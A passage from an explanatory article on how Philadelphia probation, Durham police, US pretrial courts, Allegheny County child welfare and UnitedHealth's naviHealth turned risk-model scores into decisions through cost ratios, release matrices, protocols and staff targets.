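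Only 322 of the 30,000 people in the training data had faced a murder or attempted-murder charge, so a model could be right 99 percent of the time by never predicting one. The researchers therefore sampled the two groups separately for each tree, choosing sample sizes to reflect the officials' ratio. A tree trained on more of the rare cases predicts such charges more readily and produces more false positives. Sample sizes do not translate exactly into a ratio of errors, so the team used some trial and error. The final forest made 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives, a ratio of about 9.5 to one.

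Changing the ratio therefore requires a new model, because the mix of cases affects how each tree splits the data and labels the final groups. If an official later decides that 5:1 would be fairer, somebody has to draw new samples, regrow the trees and check the results again. Elkan's advice to train on the original data and apply a threshold afterwards would have kept training separate from the choice of ratio. However, that approach requires calibrated probabilities, and the share of trees voting for an outcome is not necessarily a calibrated probability.

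The 9.5 is also a problem because it is a ratio of error counts, whereas the officials had given a ratio of costs, and the two need not match. At a cost ratio of 10:1, the threshold formula gives 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent, but only 7.2 percent of the people the forest flagged went on to face a charge. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 10, the forest's errors total 1,764 + 185 × 10 = 3,614, while flagging nobody would give 322 × 10 = 3,220. Flagging this group is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm, so the model did not follow the preference the officials had stated. The officials might have accepted that figure, given how little a false alarm worried them, and Berk and colleagues say that ratios from 7:1 to 12:1 changed the results too little for anyone to object.

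The researchers also tried a logistic regression, which flagged two people, one of them correctly. This comparison favours the forest, because hardly anyone's predicted risk reaches the default cut-off of 0.5 when only one person in a hundred has the outcome. It would have been fairer to lower the regression's cut-off to reflect the officials' ratio.

### Staffing changes the price

Accounts conflict on whether the murder model ever screened incoming cases. In March 2009 the department began running a forecast on every new case, using a model that defined danger more broadly. The model rated people high risk if it predicted a charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years, moderate risk if it predicted a charge for any other offence, and low risk if it predicted no charge.

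Officials again began with a cost ratio of 10:1. The model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise. Its leaders studied caseloads and staffing for several weeks and concluded that they could handle at most about 15 percent of cases at that level. The researchers rebuilt the model until the high-risk group was within that limit. The version that went live in November 2011 produced 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives on past cases, and the partnership gave its cost ratio as about 2.6:1.

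The department lowered the ratio because it didn't have enough officers, not because anyone had decided that a missed violent crime was only a quarter as bad as they had first thought. An analyst could have kept 10:1 as the objective, treated 15 percent as a separate constraint, and flagged the riskiest 15 percent. Combining the two in one ratio makes the department look less worried about violence than it was, and it would need another model to make use of any extra staff it hired.

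The limit on staff also affected which offences counted as serious. Including burglary and simple assault would have enlarged the high-risk group, as would forecasting over five years. The department could have kept the group small in either case by accepting more false negatives than false positives, but its leaders found that unacceptable.

### Durham's custody suites

Geoffrey Barnes, who had worked on the Philadelphia models, built a similar random forest with Durham Constabulary in north-east England. The researchers installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, in mid-2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. It had 509 trees, trained on about 104,000 custody events. It forecast whether someone under arrest would commit a serious offence, a lesser one or none over the next two years.

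The forecast affected who could join Checkpoint, a programme that let some suspects avoid prosecution if they completed a course of rehabilitation. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) explains that HART was meant to identify moderate-risk suspects, who would be eligible. The forecasts were advisory and custody officers kept their discretion, but high-risk suspects were not eligible, so a false positive in Durham could deny someone the chance to avoid prosecution. In Philadelphia, a false positive brought closer supervision and extra services.

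In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, a validation study from within the force, Urwin (2016) says that the organisation decided the cost ratios. The study reports the resulting ratio of errors, but not the ratio officials asked for. HART made 2.8 high-risk false positives for each false negative when it was built, and 2.2 when tested on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that were not used in training.

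| Model and data | Forecast high risk | Serious cases caught | False positives per false negative | Lowest cost ratio at which flagging pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, murder model | 6.3% | 43% | 9.5 | 12.9:1 |
| Philadelphia, model live from 2011 | 15.7% | 61% | 2.6 | 1.6:1 |
| HART, when built | 16.7% | 73% | 2.8 | 1.1:1 |
| HART, 2013 cases | 18.5% | 53% | 2.2 | 2.0:1 |

The last column shows false positives divided by true positives, on the assumption that correct decisions do no harm. On that measure, the later models are much easier to justify than the murder model, mainly because serious offences in general are far more common than murder.

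Urwin emphasises that only about 2 percent of the suspects forecast as low risk in 2013 went on to commit a serious offence, the error the force most wanted to avoid. But nearly half of all the suspects who committed one had been forecast as moderate or low risk. Recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham rose during the follow-up period, so the model was applying old patterns to a changed mix of crime. The balance of errors the police had chosen applied to the training data and was not guaranteed to hold for later suspects.

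Some forecasts were very close. For one suspect, 198 trees voted for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. A slightly different cost ratio could have changed the result. Police later arrested this suspect for arson with intent to endanger life and for grievous bodily harm, so the low-risk forecast counted as one of HART's most dangerous errors, even though a court found the suspect not guilty. Urwin describes two other errors of this kind, and in both the police took no further action after the arrest. Because HART used arrests as a proxy for offending, the weight the force gave to missing a serious offender also applied to suspects who were arrested but never convicted.

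Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that the force cited the resources needed to keep refining the model to meet ethical and legal requirements. The campaign group Fair Trials, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, dates the end to 2021. The figures it obtained show that Durham used HART on 12,200 people, some more than once, and that about 15 percent of the forecasts were high risk.

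In a pilot that began in 2016, HART's forecasts were right 53.8 percent of the time and custody officers' own forecasts 52.2 percent. HART's forecasts have three possible answers, so Fair Trials is too harsh in comparing its accuracy to flipping a coin, though calling everyone moderate risk would have been right for 48 percent of the 2013 cases. Overall accuracy also does not reflect the cost ratio Durham had chosen.

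A Philadelphia plan to use similar forecasts at arraignment, when a court first deals with a criminal charge, had stalled by 2016. Urwin attributes the delay largely to ethical concerns.

Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, describe HART's tilt towards false positives as a value judgement built into the model's structure. They argue that the right balance depends on what the forecast leads to, since many false positives may be tolerable if they lead to extra help but not if they lead to detention. They want developers to report accuracy at every possible cut-off and give decision-makers some room to adjust, which is difficult with a forest trained to a single ratio.

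### Scores first, conditions later

The PSA separates the two steps. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on two scales, one for failure to appear in court (FTA) and one for new criminal activity (NCA). It also assesses the likelihood of an arrest for a new violent offence. Higher scores mean a greater likelihood of failure, but the scores alone do not include a recommendation.

The recommendation comes from a separate grid. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from APPR, an initiative that helps American courts adopt the PSA, tells each jurisdiction to form a policy team and draw up this grid. Each box holds a release level for one pair of scores, and a table lists the conditions for each level. At the lowest level, defendants get court-date reminders and no additional conditions. Higher levels can add regular check-ins, curfews or electronic monitoring.

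The grid does not cover detention, which depends on federal and state law. Under APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework*, a judge may consider the scores when deciding whether to release someone, but the scores should not determine the decision. The judge uses the grid only after deciding on release. The people who set the grid therefore weigh too much supervision against too little. The grid does not address the most serious error a court can make, which is jailing someone who would have returned to court.

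### One defendant, one cell

The middle of an invented grid, built on APPR's template, might look like this:

| | NCA 3 | NCA 4 | NCA 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FTA 2** | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| **FTA 3** | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| **FTA 4** | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

Level 1 means reminders only. Level 2 adds a monthly check-in and a monthly search for new charges, and Level 3 makes the check-ins weekly. A woman charged with shoplifting scores 3 for failure to appear and 4 for new criminal activity. The judge decides to release her and finds Level 2 in the centre box. Unless something about her case justifies a departure, she must check in every month until her trial.

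Suppose the policy team now changes that box to Level 1. She then gets only reminders. Her scores and everyone else's stay the same, and nobody has to retrain a model.

The team can work out what the change is worth. Suppose 200 people a year fall into the box, they wait an average of four months for trial, and 60 of them would miss a hearing without check-ins. Level 2 requires 800 check-ins. If these prevent a fifth of the missed hearings, the county gets 12 extra appearances, or one for about every 67 check-ins. A team that keeps Level 2 is judging that an extra appearance justifies that many check-ins, even if it hasn't done the calculation.

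Much depends on whether check-ins work. According to APPR, two studies found that monitoring improved court attendance most among people at moderate or higher risk of failure. Two found that for people at lower risk, it made no difference or did harm. Research has not shown that monitoring reduces new arrests by a practically useful amount. Court reminders improve attendance by roughly 30 to 50 percent. If monitoring would do nothing for the people in a given box, Level 2 is wrong for them, however much the county wants to avoid missed hearings.

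A new team also has to fill in the grid without knowing its county's failure rates, which can't be measured until the county has used the PSA. In the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, people with a score of 1 succeeded about 90 percent of the time. APPR advises teams to start from those results and revise the grid as local data come in.

### Same scores, different counties

Each jurisdiction draws its own table, so the same prediction can lead to different treatment in different counties. Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023), in *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, collected the tables of 29 Indiana counties that all used the same risk assessment tool. The tables shared some features but differed in structure and in their options for release and supervision.

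They also gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk assessment. Allowing for how often judges typically follow such tables, Lowder and colleagues estimate that the risk assessment explains 20 to 36 percent of the variation in decisions, which they warn may limit how well the tools manage risk.

Whether a county is wrong to give weight to the charge depends on what it is trying to achieve. Someone with no criminal record who is charged with serious violence will score very low on the PSA, and APPR notes that many jurisdictions add guidance for such cases. A team might reasonably do this because a failure by that defendant could be much worse than a missed hearing. It might also be punishing people before trial for unproven charges. The table would look the same either way, so a county that weights the charge heavily ought to write down its reason. APPR also advises limiting the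 exceptions, since they may otherwise override the rule too often.

### What judges do with the recommendations

The weights a policy team gives to different errors take effect only if judges accept them. APPR cites a study in which judges usually followed their matrix, and defendants in places with a matrix came to court and stayed out of trouble more often than defendants elsewhere. But those places may have differed in other ways, and APPR has an interest in the tool's success.

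Kentucky had less encouraging results after it made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, while leaving judges free to depart from the result. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined the effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the effect wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and crime before trial both increased. Lawmakers had changed the recommended weight given to the harm of detention, but over time judges largely went back to their own weighting.

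A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave judges the PSA report and its recommendation in some cases and withheld them in others. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found in the preliminary data that the report had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, and that the recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is considered harmful enough. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions to impose cash bail, and that following the algorithm alone would have led to worse decisions than leaving them to the judge.

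These results weaken the case for simply telling judges to comply. A judge who departs from the table may know something the score omits, or may be weighing the two kinds of error by a private ratio that nobody has examined. The override rate doesn't show which. The same difficulty arose in Durham, where HART and the custody officers agreed on only 55.5 percent of early forecasts. Oswald and colleagues report that the officers avoided both extremes and put 61.4 percent of suspects in the moderate group.

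Researchers have also tried to improve the recommendations themselves. This is difficult because a fixed rule gives everyone with the same relevant facts the same recommendation, so past records do not show what would have happened under a different one. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues use assumptions about how outcomes vary between similar cases to put limits on the outcomes a new rule could produce. They then choose the rule with the best worst case, which limits the chance of adopting a rule worse than the existing one. Somebody still has to decide how bad a new crime is compared with an unnecessary restriction, but the method can identify changes that would be sensible under almost any answer. Applied to the Dane County data, it supported classifying some defendants as lower risk across a wide range of such judgments. For several other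 parts of the instrument, the data were insufficient to tell whether a change would be better.

### Who sits on the policy team

APPR considers judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, pretrial staff, jail staff, court administrators, police and victim services staff critical to a policy team. The list omits former defendants and the general public. Defence lawyers can speak for their clients' interests, but they are one group among eight, and most of the others have more reason to fear that a released defendant will commit a crime than that a defendant will be given a needless curfew. Philadelphia's consultation was even narrower, as only the department's administrators set the ratio for the murder model.

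The best reply is that outsiders can at least argue with a published matrix. The shoplifting defendant's lawyer can ask why the centre box requires monthly check-ins and compare it with the next county's. A local newspaper could print the whole matrix. If a judge imposes more than the matrix recommends, others can see that the judge has departed from a rule.

A suspect in Durham had much less information to work with. HART contained more than 4.2 million decision points, and Oswald and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop or validate it, concede that outsiders would need a huge amount of time to understand them. But people could dispute the cost ratio without reading the trees, and the force could have published that ratio as a single number. Oswald and colleagues propose that police forces justify their percentages of false positives and false negatives, and consider how to notify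 people when an algorithm informs a decision about them. Fair Trials says it is unclear whether suspects in Durham knew that HART had influenced their charges, or whether they could appeal.

Berk and colleagues saw openness as the main democratic advantage of statistical forecasts. They calculated that leaving race out of the murder model would raise its forecasting error by 2 percent, and suggested that Philadelphia's citizens or their leaders might well accept the extra error to make the process more legitimate. They could also have suggested that citizens or leaders decide on the 10:1 ratio, which affected far more of the forecasts.

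A matrix makes such an invitation easier to issue, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to respond. APPR asks the policy team to meet regularly, review the results and decide whether to change the boxes. A defendant can ask the judge for lighter conditions in her own case, but she would have to persuade the policy team, on which she has no seat, to change the box for later defendants with the same scores.

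## Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County: developers and an agency write the protocol

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, also uses a published rule to turn a risk score into a default action. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, staff at the county's Department of Human Services decide whether to send an investigator to the home. Since August 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has given them a score to help them decide. A court that adopts the PSA takes its scores as given and chooses only the grid, but in Allegheny the department and the university researchers it hired designed both the score and the rule. Some of what they decided affected which families got a visit, even though those choices looked like matters of presentation.

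### One call, four steps

Suppose a teacher reports that three siblings often come to school hungry. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool matters only for the other reports, most of which allege less severe neglect. Those other reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

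The call screener enters the allegations and the members of the household, and the software looks up the household's county records. For each child, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the department investigates. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the model, which used 126 variables from the allegations and from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records.

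The software then replaces each probability with a score from 1 to 20, based on its rank. Each score covers 5 percent of the child records in the developers' data from 2010 to 2014, so a 20 puts a child's probability in the top 5 percent. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that courts remove fewer than half of the children who score 20. A threshold of 18 catches the top 15 percent of past records, but nobody can work out how much more weight it gives to a missed case than to a false alarm unless they know the removal rate at that score.

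Third, the software takes the highest score among the children in the household. Fourth, it applies a protocol:

| Highest score | Ages of the children | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All at least 7 | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Do not investigate |
| Any other combination | | The number | None |

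The default to investigate high-risk households is harder to override than the default not to investigate low-risk ones. A supervisor who decides against investigating a high-risk household must justify the override in writing, whereas screeners can investigate a low-risk household without approval (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The protocol therefore treats missing a case as worse than investigating unnecessarily, without specifying how much worse.

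These are the rules the ACLU described in 2023. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave the same scores and ages in an April 2024 summary of research, but it called the low-risk outcome a default rather than a recommendation, the ACLU's term. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no thresholds.

### Three children, one score

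The ACLU illustrates the third step with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. Only the five-year-old is the alleged victim. If the screener saw only that child's score, she could decide freely, because the child is too young for the low-risk protocol. The average score, 11, would also leave her free to decide. Because the software takes the maximum, the 15-year-old's 18 makes an investigation the default for the whole household, which a 17 would not have done.

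There is a reasonable argument for using the maximum score. An investigator visits the household rather than one child, and the chance that a court removes any of the three children is at least as high as the chance for the child at highest risk. The department also required staff to assess every child on a referral long before it had the tool. But a teenager's score may reflect the teenager's own history, such as time on juvenile probation, and be little help in judging whether a younger sibling is going hungry.

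Using the maximum also changes what a score of 18 means. The developers ranked children against each other, so a household with several children has several chances to reach 18. If siblings' scores were unrelated, 15 percent of one-child households would reach 18, compared with 39 percent of three-child households. The real effect is smaller because siblings share parents and many records. Still, Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that 24 percent of referrals met the high-risk criteria, although only 15 percent of the original child records scored 18 or more. Ranking households against each other would have kept the share of high-risk referrals to about 15 percent.

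When the ACLU scored children separately, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20. But under the household protocol, 33 percent of Black households would have been classed as high risk, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households. Black households had higher average scores than non-Black households of the same size, so the number of children did not account for the difference.

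The auditors applied the model in use in July 2021 to test data from 2010 to 2014, so the percentages describe the labels the rule would have produced, not what screeners decided. Like the county, they counted a household as Black if the records listed anyone on the referral as Black. By the time the audit came out, the department had moved to a newer model and had not responded to two requests for comment.

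A gap in labels also doesn't show whether the tool exaggerates the risk to Black children. The model predicts removal, and if agencies and courts have been too quick to remove Black children, accurate predictions would repeat the mistake. The developers tried to address this problem by comparing the scores with hospital records. Children with a high-risk referral had 1.73 times the odds of later hospital treatment for an injury, which suggests that the scores reflect danger to children. But the figure was 1.89 for non-Black children and 1.41 for Black children, so a high-risk label was a weaker sign of injury for the group more likely to receive it. The developers also checked cancer, which neglect should not cause. They found no strong link overall, but non-Black children with a high-risk referral had 1.68 times the odds of cancer treatment, so the scores may partly reflect poor health in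 general.

### Who made the choices

Several people had a hand in the decision layer, and their reasons varied in quality.

| Choice | Who made it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Predict removal from home | Developers and department | A judge decides on removal, so the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency |
| Stop predicting repeat reports (2018) | Developers and department | High scores could reflect custody disputes, and repeat reports over-represented Black children |
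| Leave out race | Department | It did not improve accuracy |
| Use twenty equal ranks | Developers | "Not a principled decision", according to a 2018 paper that the lead developer co-wrote |
| Make investigation the default above a threshold | Department and developers | To catch as many children at risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse as possible |

The last reason cannot be the whole objective, because the department could catch every such child by investigating every call. The department must have set some limit on unnecessary investigations, but its stated aim doesn't include one. The threshold is also meant to prevent deaths and near-deaths, but the score predicts removal, a much more common outcome used as a proxy.

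The developers trained the model to maximise the AUC, which measures only how well it ranks children. When the ACLU retrained it without juvenile-probation records, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing the records would also have cut the share of affected families labelled high risk by over 10 percent. The records flag someone in 27 percent of referrals involving Black households and 9 percent of the others. Whether to include them was a policy choice, because a difference of 0.002 in the AUC can't settle it. In their first report, the developers called one of their cut-offs for selecting variables "rather arbitrary".

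The protocol changed more than once. At its launch in 2016, the tool flagged some scores for a "mandatory" investigation but had no low-risk rule. The department added one in November 2018 for households with a highest score below 11 and no children under 12, which covered about 4 percent of referrals. (Rittenhouse and colleagues give the original cut-off as below 10.) In October 2019 it extended the rule to scores of up to 12 and children as young as 7. For a family with children aged 8 and 11 and a highest score of 12, the screener would have seen the score and decided freely in September 2019. By November the protocol favoured no investigation, although the family's risk was the same. The department says its leaders drove such changes, with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis.

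### The department's defence

The department was more open about this than most agencies in its position. It invited bids in 2014, received 15, and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. It held three early meetings with stakeholders and funders, then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to three open meetings. Two outside ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, reviewed the model before its launch and found it appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than existing practice. About a third of the project's $1.19 million cost was for independent evaluations. The ACLU objects that even a careful purchase can leave policy choices to the supplier.

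The ethicists' comparison with existing practice is the department's best argument. Screeners already had access to the county's records but little guidance on how to use them. Before the tool, they chose not to investigate one in four of the children the model put at highest risk. They investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, only 1 percent of which led to a placement in care within two years.

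Stanford University researchers compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 referred afterwards. The share investigated did not rise significantly, but investigators found more children who needed further help, and the gap in case-opening rates between Black and White children narrowed. Individual screeners did not become measurably more consistent, though the researchers had enough data on only 11 of them. Repeat reports about children screeners had decided not to investigate did not fall. They rose slightly for those aged four to six, for whom the department had changed its rules on mandatory field screening.

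In its 2024 summary, the department relied heavily on a draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom had built the tool. According to the draft, the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals by 83 percent. In the version published in July 2026, the reduction is 65 percent, or 6 percentage points. Across all referrals, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, from 10.9. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement among high-risk referrals lasted.

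The published paper also counts errors. It treats a case as missed if screeners decided against an investigation and a child entered foster care within six months, and as a false positive if an investigation led to no such placement. Per 1,000 referrals:

| | Missed cases, before | Missed cases, after | False positives, before | False positives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 30 | 27 | 428 | 412 |
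| White children | 15 | 12 | 370 | 356 |

Both errors fell for both groups, so on these totals the change looks like an improvement whatever the relative weight of the two errors. Among the highest-risk referrals, however, missed cases fell while false positives rose, so the judgement there depends on that weight. Rittenhouse and colleagues think it unlikely that the extra investigations did enough harm to outweigh the gains. Their before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and it misses any harm that never led to a placement.

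Knowing that a child is at risk does not show that an investigation would help. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children just above the threshold for a default investigation with those just below it, who should otherwise be much alike. Those above it had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail. These findings are better evidence for the default than any measure of predictive accuracy, but they apply to children close to the threshold and the benefits cover a short period.

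These findings and the ACLU's come from different comparisons. The ACLU compared the labels the tool would give Black and non-Black households, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before and after they had the tool. Screeners had been investigating Black children more often than White children with the same score, so a default that applied to both could narrow the gap in investigations even while it labelled more Black households high risk.

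### What screeners did with the scores

In practice, investigation was never automatic for referrals above the "mandatory" threshold. Under the first version of the tool, screeners investigated 61 percent of those referrals and 31 percent of those with low scores. The 2024 summary cites an earlier study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory cases, a lower rate than the department's figures imply.

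Some overrides were probably sensible. During the tool's first year, a technical fault made it display some incorrect scores, most of them fairly close to the right ones. According to the department's summary, a 2020 study of these cases by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The screeners may not have noticed the fault, though. The correct scores summarised records they could read for themselves, so relying on their own judgement could have produced the same pattern.

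In 2022, Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' actual decisions with what would have happened if they had always followed the tool. By departing from it, the screeners reduced the gap between Black and White children. Some told the researchers that they disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the department never meant the tool to run without people. Still, their own finding that disparities were smaller when screeners used the tool than when they worked without it is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that disparities would have been larger if the tool had decided alone.

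Screeners had to guess why a family got its score, because the software did not show them how it weighed the family's records. According to the 2024 summary, some reran the software with slightly different information to see what changed. Some also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

A score may matter little when no default comes with it, as a study in Douglas County, Colorado, shows. The county uses a similar tool from the same university, and it randomly assigned some teams to see the scores, which they consulted only after discussing a case. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, January 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworker discussions covering 207 reports of maltreatment. The teams welcomed scores that matched their own judgement, ignored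 mid-range scores, and explained away the rest by pointing to information the model lacked. A high score changed a decision only twice, both times in favour of intervening.

The screen in Douglas County also displayed the removal rate for each score, which was 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have used those rates to set a threshold. For example, investigating only cases with a rate of 35 percent or above would imply that a missed removal is a little under twice as bad as an unnecessary investigation. Eiermann and colleagues heard the caseworkers talk only about the scores and never reason this way.

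In Allegheny, by contrast, the largest changes came among the high-risk referrals, where the protocol sets a default. That suggests the default caused much of the change, but a score can have an effect without one. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County in which supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

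Parents in Allegheny have no comparable way to resist a score. Only the screener and the supervisor see it, and the ACLU cites reporting that many families may not know the tool exists. The department points out that investigators don't see the score either, so it can't prejudice them when they visit. Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants asked for affected families to have more say in how agencies use such models. The department replied in its 2024 summary that the groups' concerns did not appear justified, and noted that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to whether the tool is biased, but not to who should set its thresholds. The department planned to train new screeners, give them feedback on their overrides, redesign the display and evaluate the tool's effects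 on children, but its plans gave families no role in setting the protocol.

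## Nursing-home coverage at UnitedHealth: managers set a target for staff

In Allegheny County, a written protocol linked the score to a default. At naviHealth, which manages nursing-home coverage for UnitedHealth's insurance plans, the link was reportedly a performance target. Managers told staff to keep patients' stays within a few percent of the length predicted by an algorithm called nH Predict. UnitedHealth says the algorithm is a planning aid that plays no part in denying care, and no court has yet decided whether that is true.

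The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for time in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that offers daily nursing and rehabilitation. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the main legal test is whether the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. The test depends on the patient's condition, regardless of how long similar patients usually stay. naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020.

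### From an average to a last day of payment

According to the complaint in a later lawsuit, which The Hospitalist summarises, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of 6 million patients, then estimates how long the patient will stay and when they will be discharged. UnitedHealth says the tool also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much help they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital.

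An average stay of 20 days may include patients who went home after 10 days and others who needed 35. The estimate is also a proxy for need, because it is based on how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told the health-news outlet STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance (remarks reproduced by the AI Incident Database). A model trained on those stays would predict too few days for patients who needed longer.

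UnitedHealth's own account shows how the estimate can affect payment. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses it to help choose when to review the case. On that date, the coordinator collects the nursing home's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director, a physician who can end coverage. The coordinator cannot deny care. A 20-day prediction might therefore lead to a review on day 18, while a longer prediction would have delayed the review by a week. If the coordinator has a reason to refer every patient who is still there, and the physician has a reason to agree, day 20 becomes the last day of payment.

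### Within 3 percent, then 1 percent

In 2023, STAT reported on internal documents showing that the company told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the projected days, then narrowed the target to 1 percent in 2023. According to Ars Technica, case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager said the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

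The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) adds that the target did not account for differences in patients' health. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Some employees spoke of a "moral crisis", according to KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024). All this comes from documents and interviews that no court has yet assessed.

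If the reports are accurate, the target was a decision layer even though no software enforced it, because it attached a penalty to any stay that differed from the prediction. A coordinator who thought a patient needed another week could still approve it, just as an Allegheny supervisor could decide against investigating a high-risk household. But the supervisor only had to write down a reason, while the coordinator reportedly risked discipline even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

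The target also replaced the objective set by Medicare's test, which requires a coordinator to find out whether the patient still needs daily skilled care. A coordinator can meet the target by making the actual stay match the predicted one, which takes no knowledge of the patient.

### A hundred patients with the same prediction

Suppose nH Predict gives 100 patients a stay of 20 days, and their true needs vary as follows. The numbers are invented.

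| Days of care needed | Patients | Days of needed care lost if payment stops at day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 15 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 25 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 125 |
| 35 | 10 | 150 |

The average need is 20 days, so the prediction is as good as an average can be. One percent of 20 days is just under five hours. If managers apply the band to each patient and count whole days, only a 20-day stay meets the target. Payment then stops too early for 35 of the 100 patients, who lose 275 days of care in total. A 3 percent band would cut care short for the same 35 patients, because it allows only about 14 hours. The 1 percent band would allow an extra day only if the prediction was at least 100 days.

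Forty patients recover before day 20 and go home when they do, because Medicare does not cover people who no longer need daily skilled care. Keeping them until day 20 would add 275 unneeded days and cancel the savings. The band therefore works as a ceiling, and the insurer pays for 1,725 days instead of 2,000. If a developer later retrained the model on those stays, its average prediction would fall to about 17 days, which would lower the ceiling too.

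A fixed cut-off at day 20 also implies a judgement about how bad it is to refuse a day of needed care (a false negative) compared with paying for a day of unneeded care (a false positive). Moving everyone's cut-off to day 25 would give five needed days to 35 patients and five unneeded days to 65. Keeping it at day 20 makes sense only if a false negative is less than about 1.9 times as bad as a false positive. This assumes that nobody can tell the patients apart on day 20. A coordinator who has read the therapist's notes often can, but the target discourages acting on that knowledge.

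STAT's *Denied by AI* describes the 1 percent figure as an overall target, so managers may have averaged it over many patients, which would be gentler than applying it to each one. A coordinator who gave these 100 patients exactly the care they needed would use 2,000 days and meet the target. But in about 37 percent of other groups of 100 drawn at random from the same population, giving patients the care they needed would exceed the predicted total by more than 1 percent, just by chance. Smaller caseloads would vary more, and a coordinator whose patients were sicker than the model could detect would go over even more often. A coordinator over the limit could most easily get back under it by ending a patient's stay early.

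### UnitedHealth's position

When the lawsuit began in November 2023, a UnitedHealth spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In its February 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group says that only its roughly 122 medical directors deny coverage, and that they judge each case individually without relying on nH Predict. It also says that since May 2023 coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorisation, the approval a plan gives before a patient enters a facility.

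All of this could be true even if the target helped determine when payment stopped. The denial is about what physicians rely on when they refuse care, but the reported target applied to coordinators, who influence which cases reach a physician and when. The physician would then be responsible for a refusal that a manager's target had helped cause.

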